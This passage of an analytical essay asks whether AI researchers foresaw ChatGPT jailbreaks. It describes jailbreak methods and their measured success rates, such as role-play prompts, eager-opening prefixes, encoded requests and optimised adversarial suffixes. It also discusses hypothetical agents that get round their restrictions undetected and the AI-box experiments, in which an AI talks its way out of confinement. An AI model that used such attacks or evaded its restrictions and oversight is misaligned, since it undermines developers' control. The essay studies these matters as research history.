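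His preferred remedy was to restrict an AI to a list of approved kinds of action, rather than let it do anything not banned. A chatbot built that way would answer only approved kinds of question, so it would be hard to sell as a general-purpose assistant.

The article's evidence that such things happen comes from human behaviour. When a government outlaws a profitable practice, businesses often move to a similar one that barely complies with the letter of the law. A reader of another post on the subject gave the example of Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's computer program, which devised strategies for a naval wargame. Several times, when the rules changed, Eurisko found a similar strategy that the new rules allowed.

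### Learning from patches

The Arbital article was about a kind of system very unlike a chatbot, as Paul Christiano's comments on it show. Christiano agreed that the problem would defeat any system told to maximise something subject to a list of exceptions. But he therefore expected that nobody sensible would build one, because the approach "looks totally doomed". Yudkowsky suggested that their real disagreement was about whether advanced AIs would be maximisers at all, and promised to make that condition explicit in the article.

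ChatGPT differed from the machines both of them had described. Nobody had given it an explicit goal like "human happiness", and the finished chatbot wrote replies without scoring plans by their consequences. But in December 2022, OpenAI's staff were in much the same position as the programmers in the heroin story. They trained ChatGPT out of one trick and found that a longer version of the trick worked. Christiano had expected reasonable people to avoid this position, but he was only half right, since OpenAI was using a training method he had helped to develop.

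*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a post in the same tradition, is closer to what refusal training attempts. It describes a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its makers add a rule against breaking white vases, but it then breaks a blue one, so they add rules for blue and other colors. A better robot would treat the rules as examples and conclude that it should not break any vases. An AI that generalized further might infer from rules against vacuuming the cat and bleaching paintings that it should not imprison small children. The post leaves open whether an AI could learn this much from examples, and whether it would learn to manipulate its makers instead.

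One reader thought neural networks would probably do well at this, because training tends to find the simplest rule that fits the examples, and "break no vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Someone replied that this helps only when the rule we want is also the simplest one. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be a simpler fit to the evidence than the rule they hoped to teach.

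The same disagreement applies to refusals. A network may well find it easier to learn to decline requests that resemble the examples in its training than to decline to help with a particular task however someone asks. InstructGPT's training had generalized to some unfamiliar kinds of request but not others, so there was evidence for both sides in 2022. ChatGPT's refusals turned out to be similarly uneven.

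### Do jailbreaks confirm the argument?

In December 2022, someone asked why reliable refusals were taking so long when the failures were so prominent and embarrassing. Yudkowsky offered a guess. To predict internet text, a network has to learn complicated abilities that many parts of it come to rely on. If developers then train it not to use an ability, the training will probably produce a small patch that blocks the ability in some places before it removes the ability entirely. A request for a poem about hot-wiring a car happens to avoid the patch. He argued that a person who tries several approaches can get around a patch more easily than the developers can add one, even though the developers have more time and more access to the system. He added that nobody understood the inside of a network well enough to check this explanation.

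This was how he connected jailbreaks to the nearest unblocked strategy, and the two do line up closely.

| | The AI in the article | A jailbreak of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Who searches | The AI | Users |
| What they search through | Plans | Prompts |
| What they want | Human happiness | The answer that ChatGPT refused to give |
| The block | A penalty on heroin | Training to refuse direct requests |
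| A neighbour that escapes it | Cocaine | The same request as a poem |
| Why new neighbours keep appearing | The AI gets smarter | More people try, and they share what works |

All three of Yudkowsky's conditions hold if we treat the user as the one searching. A user who is refused still wants the answer and tries something similar, there are endless ways to phrase a request, and nobody can define a harmful request exactly.

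The objection to the first row comes from Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of AI catastrophe at around 5%. His *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), a long reply to a podcast interview, criticises Yudkowsky's wish that AI researchers would think like computer-security experts. It does not address the heroin story, but the same point applies. "ChatGPT isn't trying to jailbreak itself", Pope wrote. The user devises the clever part of a jailbreak, and ChatGPT does not steer ordinary conversations towards wording that would let it break OpenAI's rules.

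Pope thought this changes what counts as success. A security measure that stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers switch to the ones that work, but a training method that produces an AI with good values 99% of the time is, in his view, close to a full solution, because nothing then searches for the other 1%. He accepted that some users do search for failures once a model is public, and that a clever user can quickly make ChatGPT fail. But he denied that good values require resistance to every possible input. He argued that torture or starvation could make almost anyone act badly, yet we don't conclude that everyone has bad values, and instead consider whether a person tries to avoid such situations.

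Pope also suggested that ChatGPT already had a weak preference of this kind, because when asked ordinary questions it appeared not to want to be jailbroken. This is weak evidence, since much of what ChatGPT said about itself was false.

One person who replied to Pope argued that the AI could still belong in the first row. If a language model works as an agent with a lasting goal of its own, its restrictions will sometimes rule out the most effective way to reach that goal, which gives it a reason to get around them. Developers who notice this and train against it may end up favouring agents that do it undetected. The person was unsure how this would turn out, since an agent might care more about its restrictions than about its goal. The argument also concerns a different system from the chatbot of December 2022, which had no project to pursue from one conversation to the next.

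But a defender of Yudkowsky doesn't need that reply, because the formula for $X_i$ has no term for who is searching. If a block has gaps and the options are rich enough, anyone who searches hard will tend to find a gap close to what they originally wanted. A reader who accepted this in the mid-2010s, and noticed that a public chatbot would have thousands of motivated users, could have predicted that patches would keep failing. This seems right, so the idea deserves some credit as foresight.

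Jailbreaks do much less to confirm the danger that Yudkowsky had in mind. The AI in his example arrived at heroin, then at cocaine, while its programmers were doing their best to stop it and nobody else was involved. In a jailbreak, a person supplies both the aim and the ingenuity, so a successful one is weak evidence of what the model would do if left alone. Better evidence would come from how models behave when nobody is attacking them, and Pope's observation that the vast majority of ChatGPT's ordinary conversations stayed where OpenAI wanted them is mildly reassuring. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that ChatGPT was never the kind of consequence-weighing agent his argument required. In that case, neither its good behaviour nor its jailbreaks are evidence for or against his argument.

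The two versions also differ in what happens as models improve. When the AI searches, more intelligence makes the problem worse because it adds options. A more capable model gives users only a little extra help with their search, and it may either see through more of their disguises or follow more elaborate ones. The idea of the nearest unblocked strategy doesn't settle which of these effects is larger, so we can't use it to predict whether the next model will be harder to jailbreak.

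The way developers train chatbots is a closer match to the heroin story. RLHF pushes a model towards whatever the reward model scores highly, and the reward model has gaps. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, points out that reward models for language still give high scores to some gibberish. This is why developers penalise drift from the earlier model, as the $\beta$ term in InstructGPT's training does. Here an automatic search runs into the gaps in an imperfect measure without any hostile user. If Yudkowsky had wanted to show that his argument applied to language models, this would have been a better example than the poems.

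### What the research agendas covered

Existential-risk researchers wrote lists of practical problems to work on, as well as thought experiments about runaway agents. The lists show whether they were thinking about hostile users at all.

The best known is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues including Christiano. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a later guide, calls it a landmark and gives its five problems:

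- avoiding harmful side effects, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase;
- reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing the job;
- scalable oversight, or supervising work that is too expensive to check in full;
- safe exploration, or trying new actions without causing a disaster;
- robustness to distributional change, or coping with situations unlike those in training.

Amodei and colleagues framed all of this as preventing accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), which Deborah Raji co-wrote, quotes their definition of an accident as a case where a designer has some objective in mind and the resulting system does something harmful and unexpected. A jailbreak could just about qualify, though people disagree about whether OpenAI found ChatGPT's failures unexpected. But the 2016 paper sorts accidents by where the design process went wrong, which directs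 attention to the developer's choices and leaves no obvious place for an attacker who turns up after release.

Of the problems on the 2016 list, distributional change is the closest to jailbreaking. A harmful request written in verse is probably unlike most of the examples in refusal training, and a model that handled unfamiliar situations well would still refuse it. However, unfamiliar situations normally arise by chance, whereas a jailbreaker picks one because the model fails there. Researchers could therefore have made real progress on distributional change and still left ChatGPT nearly as easy to jailbreak.

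*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) filled this gap by including resilience to adversaries in its main list of problems, which the 2016 list had not done. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarises its four problems as robustness to both unusual situations and adversaries; monitoring AI systems; aligning their goals with what their designers intended; and "systemic safety", which concerns the wider setting in which people use them and includes cyberattacks that AI makes worse.

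It would be odd to give existential-risk researchers sole credit for this paper, which has four authors. Dan Hendrycks belongs to both the existential-risk and the robustness groups, and Nicholas Carlini is a robustness researcher. Jacob Steinhardt, who ran the forecasting contest on robustness, had also worked on the 2016 paper. John Schulman co-founded OpenAI and co-wrote both the 2016 list and the InstructGPT paper. His involvement gives some support to Christiano's guess that OpenAI's staff knew their refusals would not hold, because it means at least one senior person there had publicly endorsed the view that nobody had solved resilience to adversaries. But it doesn't show how often he expected the refusals to fail.

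Existential-risk researchers had also thought about persuasion, but with the AI persuading the human. In the AI-box experiments, which began in 2002, Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a text conversation and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into letting it out. In a jailbreak, a human talks the AI out of its restrictions. Conversation defeats a safeguard in both cases, and a reader could have asked how well an AI would do as the gatekeeper. But most people took the experiments as a lesson about human weakness in the face of a superior intelligence, which gave no reason to expect that an AI would be easy to persuade.

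### Would more capable systems be more robust?

In a March 2023 essay, FAR.AI criticized its own field, AI safety, for often assuming that adversarial robustness would be "solved naturally" as systems became more capable and general. It added in a footnote that researchers focused on existential risk had given robustness comparatively little attention.

If this is accurate, it affects the grades, because anyone who made that assumption expected larger models to fix the problem. But the essay names nobody who made it, and FAR.AI had some reason to describe the neglect as widespread, because it was proposing a research programme to address it. The essay is an informed recollection from people inside the community rather than a record of what anyone wrote.

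The closest thing to an example is in Astral Codex Ten, where Scott Alexander recalled in December 2022 that about ten years earlier people were saying that any AI smart enough to cause trouble would also be smart enough to know its programmers did not want it to. He does not say who they were, and they sound more like critics of the safety community than members of it. He thought ChatGPT counted against their view, since it could explain very well what its makers wanted and then do something else. He didn't rule the view out completely, because he had heard rumours that smarter models in development did a little better.

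Those people were also making a different claim from the one that FAR.AI describes. They claimed that a smart AI will understand what its makers intend, while FAR.AI describes the assumption that a smart AI will make fewer exploitable mistakes. Someone could consistently reject the first claim and accept the second. The first may well be true, but as Alexander pointed out, an AI can understand a wish without acting on it.

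There was a reasonable case for the second. Most known adversarial examples look like incompetence. A network that mistakes a panda for a gibbon has failed to learn what pandas look like, and one that saw pictures as people do should not make that mistake. FAR.AI cites evidence that pre-training (general training before a model learns its specific task), greater depth and more data all make image classifiers more robust. Anthropic's red-teaming similarly found that RLHF chatbots became harder to attack as they grew larger.

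FAR.AI's main evidence on the other side comes from the board game Go. Its researchers trained an opponent to play against KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. The opponent took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it beat a superhuman version of the program in 97% of games. The researchers had chosen Go because they expected Go programs to be hard to attack. These programs are built to withstand an adversary, and they look ahead through possible moves instead of relying on a neural network's initial output.

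Looking ahead did help against some attacks. An early version of the opponent beat KataGo 99% of the time when KataGo did not look ahead, but lost once KataGo examined 32 positions. A later version still won 76% of its games when KataGo examined 10 million, although KataGo plays well above human level when it examines only 2,048. More capability therefore removed one weakness but left another. A Go player on the team then learned the strategy and, after a few games, frequently beat Leela Zero, a different program. As with DAN, a person could copy the trick once it had been found, though in this case a program had found it.

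Making a system more robust may also make it worse at other things. In 2022 the image classifier with the best guaranteed accuracy under attack got 84% of ordinary pictures right, a level that classifiers without such protection had reached four years earlier. If developers have to give up performance to gain robustness, the most capable system at any given time may be one of the easier ones to exploit. The assumption was general, so Go programs and image classifiers are counterexamples to it even though they are not chatbots.

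FAR.AI also explains why a community so concerned with catastrophe might have cared little about attacks by users. FAR.AI itself worried mainly about helper systems, such as the reward model in RLHF, that train or check a more powerful AI. If the powerful AI can exploit its helper, the training goes wrong and the result may be dangerous. An AI that had good goals but could be tricked would not necessarily be dangerous, especially if it could repair its own faults. Someone who thinks the greatest risk is a superintelligence with bad goals will naturally give low priority to a chatbot that can be tricked into giving forbidden instructions. Not everyone neglected such attacks, since Christiano contributed to both Redwood's injury classifier and the bird-or-bicycle contest.

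### Grades for the existential-risk researchers

The grades are based on the works above that appeared before ChatGPT. Existential-risk researchers wrote a lot, much of it in blog posts and comment threads, so a grade of *absent* is less certain for them than for the robustness researchers, who mostly published papers.

The claim that training hides a capability without removing it is rated *implied*. The heroin story assumes that a penalty changes what the AI chooses but not what it can do. Applying this to refusals requires one inference, that training against an answer acts like a penalty on it. Yudkowsky did not state the claim outright until December 2022, too late to count as a prediction.

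The claim that users will attack on purpose also deserves the grade *implied*. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* treats adversaries as a central difficulty, and the Future of Life Institute noticed in 2016 that Microsoft had failed to anticipate trolls. Neither said that users of a future chatbot would try to defeat its training. The ethics critics were more explicit, telling developers to expect attacks like the one on Tay.

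None of these works predicts that plain language will be enough to jailbreak a model. Arbital describes an AI that looks for loopholes in its own goals, and the research agendas don't discuss how someone might attack a language model. The likeliest exception is *Simulators*, published in September 2022 by the pseudonymous writer janus. *Simulators* describes models like GPT-3 as simulators that can play many different characters, depending on the prompt. It is a small inference from this that a user could ask for a character who doesn't refuse, so a generous grader could call the prediction *implied*. The safety concerns of many Anthropic researchers suggest that they belong in this group too. If they are included, the group's grade rises to *stated* because of "4chan mode".

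Existential-risk researchers receive a grade of *absent* on automation and transfer. Researchers such as Carlini, who co-wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, were doing that work.

The claim that patches and larger models will not end the problem for years is the hardest to grade, because the community seems to have held two opposite expectations. Yudkowsky came close to stating the claim when he wrote that the problem would recur each time someone patched an AI and its options then grew. But he was writing about an AI that does its own searching, so applying his conclusion to ChatGPT means treating the user as the one who searches. FAR.AI recalled in March 2023, without naming anyone, that many of his colleagues had expected robustness to arrive along with capability. The claim would rate *denied* if any of them had said so in a dated text, but this recollection is not enough to support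 that grade, so the claim stays at *implied*.

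## What did the public hear from either camp?

When ChatGPT came out, few legislators or newspaper readers had read a paper about image classifiers or a thought experiment about heroin. They had heard about AI risk mostly through open letters, statements of principle, policy reports and popular books. By 2018 robustness researchers had learned that a defence trained into a network usually fails once an opponent adapts to it. At least one prominent policy report conveyed much of this lesson, but it discussed attackers who fool security or driving systems and did not cover users who persuade a model to ignore its training.

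The comparison covers one passage of the 2017 Asilomar Principles and the main text of three other documents: a 2015 open letter, the research priorities attached to it, and a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI. All four come from existential-risk researchers and people who worked with them, so they can't show what the ethics critics told the public.

The comparison leaves out four books: Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI*, and *Rebooting AI* by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis. It also leaves out four sources from after ChatGPT's release: the March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, the "Stochastic Parrots" authors' reply to it, the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement, and that month's US Senate hearing on AI. Any of these eight might discuss adversarial examples or jailbreaks at length.

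### The 2015 letter and its research priorities

The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is a short open letter that more than 8,000 people signed. Galef (2015) announced it on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* and listed coverage by thirteen outlets, including the BBC and CNBC. The signatories wanted research to make AI "robust and beneficial", so that it does what people want. The letter does not mention adversarial examples or people trying to defeat a system's restrictions. Computer security appears once, in a list of fields that could contribute to the research.

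*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) sets out the research that the letter recommended. It doesn't mention adversarial examples either, although it has two sections on security. It defines security as preventing "intentional manipulation by unauthorized parties". Someone who got ChatGPT to explain a crime in verse manipulated it intentionally, but the definition doesn't cover him because he was an authorised user.

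Their examples also involve a different kind of flaw, such as Heartbleed, a bug in widely used encryption software that let attackers read a server's memory. A programmer can find and fix a bug like that in the code, but a network that refuses a request in prose and grants it in verse may be running exactly the code its developers intended.

Russell and colleagues came closer to the problem when they discussed proofs. They wrote that a proof about an AI system has the form

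$$\text{environment satisfies } \phi \;\Rightarrow\; \text{behaviour satisfies } \psi$$

and can let people down in two ways. The assumption $\phi$ may be false in the real world, or the requirement $\psi$ may not capture what people wanted. For a chatbot, $\psi$ might be that it never explains how to hot-wire a car, and $\phi$ that users phrase their requests roughly as the training examples did. A jailbreak makes $\phi$ false. Russell and colleagues had in mind designers who only partly know the environment their system will work in, and did not consider a person who studies the assumption in order to break it.

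They also pointed out the limits of the guarantees available for systems that learn. In simplified form, a typical guarantee is

$$\Pr\left[\text{err}(h) \le \epsilon\right] \ge 1-\delta$$

where $h$ is the trained model and $\text{err}(h)$ is how often it errs on new inputs drawn in the same way as its training data. If $\epsilon$ is 0.001 and $\delta$ is 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that training will produce a model that errs on no more than one such input in 1,000. This is a promise about average failures, so it gives no protection against an opponent who goes looking for the worst ones. Russell and colleagues called the settings in which such guarantees hold "somewhat unrealistic", and added that useful ones would need a prohibitive amount of data. A reader who asked what would happen if an enemy chose the inputs would have been most of the way to the robustness researchers'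 lesson.

They were unsure whether progress in AI would make security easier or harder in the long run, but thought that, from a cryptographic perspective, the conflict appeared to favour defenders. Adding one bit to a secret key takes the defender almost no effort and doubles the number of keys an attacker must try. Nobody has found a similarly easy way to make neural networks so much harder to attack. Carlini and Wagner showed in 2017 that retraining an image classifier to flag attacks forced attackers to make changes only about 10% larger.

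It would be harsh to fault a 2015 text for this. Szegedy and colleagues had named adversarial examples only about a year before the letter, and most of the broken defences came later. Russell and colleagues also warned repeatedly that their lists were not exhaustive.

### "Getting hacked"

The Asilomar Principles, which the Future of Life Institute coordinated in 2017, are 23 short statements about how people should develop AI. The institute counts 1,200 AI and robotics researchers among those who signed. One research question on the list is how to build robust systems that "do what we want without malfunctioning or getting hacked".

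That wording reached legislators in a California resolution that reproduces the principles, the text of which is on the bill-tracking site LegiScan. But a legislator who read "getting hacked" would probably picture someone breaking into a company's computers and stealing or altering its software. A jailbreak is a hack only in a looser sense, because the user is allowed to send the system text and doesn't change the software. A reader couldn't tell from the phrase that a system could work as built, with nobody breaking in, and still do what its developers had trained it not to do.

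### The report on malicious use

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) addressed policymakers as well as researchers. The report, which has 26 authors, grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. Its two lead authors worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and the Future of Life Institute paid for part of the work. It therefore belongs mainly to the existential-risk camp, though some of its authors came from computer security and civil-liberties organisations.

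*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "adversarial example", in the singular or plural, 11 times outside its references, six in the main text and five in an appendix of questions for further research. The first is in the executive summary, so people who read only that section could have seen it. Brundage and colleagues count adversarial examples among AI's "novel unresolved vulnerabilities" and predict that attacks exploiting such weaknesses will become more typical as AI systems spread.

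This is an explicit, dated prediction of deliberate attacks on AI systems in general. It is stronger than anything in the existential-risk research agendas and about as good as the ethics critics' warnings after Tay. If it counts for the existential-risk researchers, their grade on the claim that users will attack on purpose should rise from *implied* to *stated*.

In the report by Brundage and colleagues, the passages on computer security are closer to jailbreaking than most of those that mention adversarial examples. The researchers warn that developers had paid relatively little attention to making AI-based defences robust against attackers who anticipate them. They cite a program that two of them had helped train, by trial and error, to alter malware so that it would get past machine-learning virus detectors.

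They also describe VirusTotal, a Google service that runs an uploaded file through more than 60 security tools. An attacker could upload many variants of one malicious program and keep the one that best evaded the tools. ChatGPT's first users did much the same when they reworded prompts it had refused. Brundage and colleagues also note that attackers can learn from patches by buying antivirus software and studying what each update changes.

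They recommended that AI developers use red teaming extensively, and they asked whether it could find most serious vulnerabilities or whether there would be too many ways to attack. In the appendix, they also asked what the equivalent of "patching" would be for an AI system, whether companies should pay people who report AI-specific exploits, and whether people should assume AI systems are vulnerable until proven secure. These questions were all relevant to OpenAI when it released ChatGPT in November 2022.

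Some of the people involved were later in a position to do so. Jan Leike and Amanda Askell attended the workshop and afterwards co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei co-wrote the report while at OpenAI and later helped found Anthropic, where staff discovered the "4chan mode" attack. The workshop's rules kept participants' remarks anonymous, so the report doesn't show what any of them expected.

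### A tool that is also the target

Even the report by Brundage and colleagues does not discuss users talking a chatbot out of trained refusals. They divided the new threats into two kinds. Attackers might use AI to do things they could not do before, or they might exploit weaknesses in defenders' AI systems. In a jailbreak, the same system is both the attacker's tool and his target, because he exploits a weakness in someone else's model to make it work for him.

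In their scenarios, attackers use chatbots to win a victim's trust over a long conversation or to negotiate with people whose files they have locked. The attackers don't have to persuade these chatbots to help, because the chatbots were never trained to refuse. The adversarial examples are aimed at other people's machines. In the main illustration, someone changes a few pixels in the image of a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it and crashes.

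A proposal for controlling access to AI connected the two kinds of threat. Under "central access licensing", a company would run an AI system on its own computers and let customers use it without giving them the code, as OpenAI later did with ChatGPT. The company could limit how fast people used the system and forbid malicious uses in its terms. Brundage and colleagues saw that this depends on whether the provider can tell which uses are malicious. Narayanan and Kapoor later used this difficulty to argue against relying on the model itself to prevent misuse. Brundage and colleagues also saw that customers might copy the system by sending it many queries and studying the answers. They did not suggest training the system to refuse malicious requests.

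The other near miss is in the conclusion, where Brundage and colleagues looked further ahead and imagined powerful systems with a "just add your own goals" property. People could turn such systems to dangerous ends by hacking them or by building new ones. This fairly describes the purpose of a jailbreak, although "hacking" suggests more skill than ChatGPT's users needed. Brundage and colleagues limited the body of the report to technology that existed or was plausible within five years. DAN appeared about two months before that period ended, although they never claimed that their scenarios covered everything.

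They were also fairly hopeful about defence. They discussed adversarial examples in a passage on encouraging trends, because academics had good incentives to work on hard problems. They expected protecting people from manipulation to be much harder than protecting digital systems from attack. But an incentive to solve a problem is weak evidence that anyone will solve it soon, and Athalye and colleagues reported at about the same time that seven of nine recent defences relied on broken gradients. A policymaker could easily have concluded that the weakness was real but that researchers had it under control.

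### Why the lesson did not travel

The most obvious explanation is that there was very little to warn about. Even Facebook's contest between crowdworkers and a filter came a year after the 2018 report, and chatbots with trained refusals became widely available only with ChatGPT. This explains why none of these authors described a jailbreak. It is a weaker explanation for why they did not state the general lesson that people can probably get a network to do what its developers have trained it not to do, since they could have said that in one sentence without knowing anything about chatbots. The public texts of 2023 would test this explanation better, because jailbreaks had been in the news for months by then and silence would need another cause.

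Brundage and colleagues offered their own explanation, writing that work on AI's effects on society had paid more attention to unintended harms, such as algorithmic bias, than to people deliberately undermining security. AI safety research, in their view, also focused on harm that designers and users did not intend. If they were right, both camps neglected deliberate attacks, though for different reasons. They had some motive to exaggerate a gap that their report was meant to fill, but on the safety side the record supports them. Amodei, who co-wrote the report, had led the 2016 paper that framed AI safety as the prevention of accidents.

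This explanation is only partly right for the ethics critics. Much of their work did concern harm from ordinary use. Gehman and colleagues, for example, counted toxic continuations of sentences from the web. But Tay was one of the critics' best-known cases, and Miller and colleagues had learned from it to expect attacks. They were more interested in who should be held responsible for the result than in how long a safeguard would last.

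Existential-risk writers were often more concerned with an AI trying to escape than with a person trying to jailbreak it. Russell and colleagues suggested building "containers" for AI systems whose behaviour might be dangerous, and defending against attacks from "within" a system as well as from outside. Concern about escape helps explain what they chose to discuss under security, but it wasn't the whole community's focus. Existential-risk researchers led the 2018 report, and nearly all the attackers in it are human.

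The way robustness researchers presented their results may have contributed to the problem. They reported accuracy on small photographs in papers for other specialists, and the example that reached policymakers was the stop sign, which is memorable but makes the weakness look like a fault in machine vision. A legislator who thought, as Gilmer and colleagues did, that an attacker could simply knock the sign over might reasonably have dismissed adversarial examples as a curiosity, and would have had no reason to connect them with a chatbot that declines to discuss crime.

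Lack of contact between the fields is a weaker explanation, at least for the people who wrote and signed these texts. Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of the 2013 paper that named adversarial examples, signed the 2015 letter. Ian Goodfellow, another co-author, is the first person Brundage and colleagues thank for comments on their report.

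## Which explanation of the failure has later research supported?

The grades so far rest on what each group predicted would happen to refusals. Groups with quite different explanations of why refusals fail could therefore earn the same grade, even if some of those explanations were wrong. Since 2023, researchers have systematically attacked refusal-trained models and examined the internals of some of them, so we can now test the explanations too.

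### What each explanation leads one to expect

Yudkowsky guessed in December 2022 that refusal training adds small patches to a model and leaves its underlying ability to answer intact. If this patch account is right, jailbroken models should give competent answers, refusals should fail on requests unlike the training examples, and anyone who can edit a model should be able to remove its refusals without damaging much else.

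According to the comprehension account, refusals fail because a model does not understand the rules it recites. This follows fairly naturally from Bender and colleagues' claim that language models put words together without reference to meaning, although they never applied that claim to refusals. If the account is right, a refusal should depend on a request's wording and style, and nothing inside the model should represent a disguised request as harmful.

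Robustness researchers offer the most general explanation, that any learned function fails on inputs chosen to defeat it. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) wrote that for any trained network and any behaviour, one can almost always construct an input that causes the behaviour. If so, refusals can fail without having any special flaw. This explanation predicts that search programs will break refusal-trained models, that some successful inputs will be gibberish, and that inputs found on one model will often work on another.

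All three accounts predict that ChatGPT's refusals would fail when someone asked for a poem, so the release-day jailbreaks don't show which account is right. The useful evidence comes from cases where the accounts predict different results.

### Competing aims and gaps in training

*Jailbroken*, a July 2023 paper co-written by Jacob Steinhardt, proposed two causes. Both are easier to see in a harmless hypothetical case, where a cinema has trained its chatbot to follow customers' instructions and never to reveal how a film ends.

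One customer asks the chatbot to begin its reply with an enthusiastic promise to tell all. The instruction looks innocent, and training penalised the chatbot for refusing innocent instructions, so it writes the promise. A refusal would then be an odd continuation, because people seldom promise something in one sentence and decline in the next. The paper calls this cause *competing objectives*. Training gave the chatbot several objectives, and the attacker uses the others to counteract the objective of refusing.

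Another customer uses Morse code to ask about the ending. The chatbot learned Morse code from the internet, but in training its owners showed it only refusals of plain English questions. It can decode the question but hasn't been trained to refuse it. This is *mismatched generalisation*, where a model's abilities extend further than its safety training.

Mismatched generalisation nearly restates the patch account. In the discussion that followed Yudkowsky's guess, other people had already suggested a reason for it: developers had far more data for teaching abilities than for teaching restraint. One of them contrasted the roughly 300 billion tokens of text used to train GPT-3 with the 20,000 or so human comparisons collected for OpenAI's WebGPT model. Competing objectives adds a pull towards answering, which the patch account lacks. Such a pull could come from InstructGPT's training formula,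 which rewards the model for staying close to its earlier version as well as for pleasing the raters. *Jailbroken* argues that a larger model would not remove this conflict, because it comes from what developers train the model to do.

The researchers tested 30 methods on GPT-4, the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They began with 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming. Without any disguise, GPT-4 answered 3% of these requests and Claude none. The best combination of methods raised this to 94% for GPT-4, and a slightly different one got 84% from Claude. At least one method worked on every request for every model. The team then tried the three best methods on 317 new requests, and at least one succeeded on 96% of them with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude. (They counted any answer that stayed on topic, whether or not it was accurate.)

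The 2023 paper "Jailbroken" tested whether competing objectives explained the failures by changing details of some attacks. Asking GPT-4 to begin with an eager opening worked on 7 of the 32 requests, while asking for a neutral greeting worked on 2. Forbidding the usual phrases of a refusal worked on 8, while reversing those rules to encourage an apology worked on none. The numbers are small, but both comparisons fit that explanation.

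Claude v1.3 shows clearer signs of a patch. Anthropic had apparently trained it to refuse harmful role-play, the weakness its own staff had found with "4chan mode". *Jailbroken* reports that all the role-play attacks failed on Claude, although its detailed results show that one popular prompt, which combined a role with a rant about content policies, worked on about 9% of requests. Claude also refused a harmless control question when it was put in a role-play prompt, yet encoding the text of a request worked on 38%. Anthropic seems to have trained the model to refuse role-play itself without addressing other ways of disguising a request.

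This result fits the patch and comprehension accounts equally well. One would expect it from a patch over role-play, and also from a model that reacts to the form of a request without understanding what makes it harmful.

The experiments also showed that a larger model can be harder to jailbreak with one method and easier with another. A popular role-play prompt worked on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% with GPT-4. When the requests were encoded, GPT-3.5 Turbo usually couldn't decode them and answered only 3%, while GPT-4, the more capable model, could decode them and answered 34%.

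Neither company had published its training data, so the team could only infer what the data lacked. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two causes a prominent hypothesis and said the reasons for particular failures were insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports experimental support for mismatched generalisation, from experiments that combined attacks a model can resist individually. This extends the earlier finding that combinations worked best, but a successful attack is only indirect evidence about why the refusal was weak.

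### Attacks found by a program

In mid-2023, the available search programs did not work very well on chatbots, which was awkward for the robustness account. Carlini and colleagues gave two of these programs control of 30 tokens in a user's message and tested whether they could make a model produce a chosen toxic phrase. In the easier of two set-ups, the better program succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2 and 61% on LLaMA, a newer model with no safety training. It succeeded 8% of the time on Vicuna, a version of LLaMA that its developers had trained to avoid such output, so at face value, safety training had made the model robust.

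Carlini and colleagues suspected that the search programs were at fault instead. To test this, they used brute force to find short inputs that made GPT-2 produce a very unlikely next word, which gave them puzzles with known solutions. They then ran the search programs on these puzzles. The better program solved 11% of them, and 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Because the programs missed most of the solutions known to exist, their failure to break a model is very weak evidence that the model can resist attack.

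The researchers next tested open models that accept pictures as well as text. Text is hard to attack mainly because words can't be adjusted gradually the way pixels can, so the standard methods from image research work on these models almost unchanged. The attacks succeeded every time on all the models tested, including one trained with RLHF. Given a doctored picture, one model offered advice on escaping justice for a crime, but the advice was rather poor, which the researchers attributed to the model's limited competence.

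From these results they conjectured that a better search program might do to text-only models what the pictures had done. About a month later, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described such a program. It adds a string of tokens to the end of a request and keeps adjusting the string to make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The program resembles Wallace and colleagues' search for triggers. It differs mainly in that it considers changes at every position in the string before choosing one, and can develop a string against several models at once.

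A string that the program developed using 25 requests worked on 84% of 100 new ones when tested on the chat version of Llama-2, a small open model from Meta. The best older program reached 35%. Zou and colleagues then tried strings developed on open models against commercial chatbots, whose parameters they could not see. The table shows the share of 388 harmful requests that each chatbot answered.

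| Chatbot | No attack | Best single short string | Any of four strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| PaLM-2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

(The running text of the paper gives 53.6% for GPT-4, the figure that Schneier passed on in July 2023. PaLM-2's figures are somewhat flattering to the attacker, because the researchers looked at eight replies to each request and counted a success if any of them complied.)

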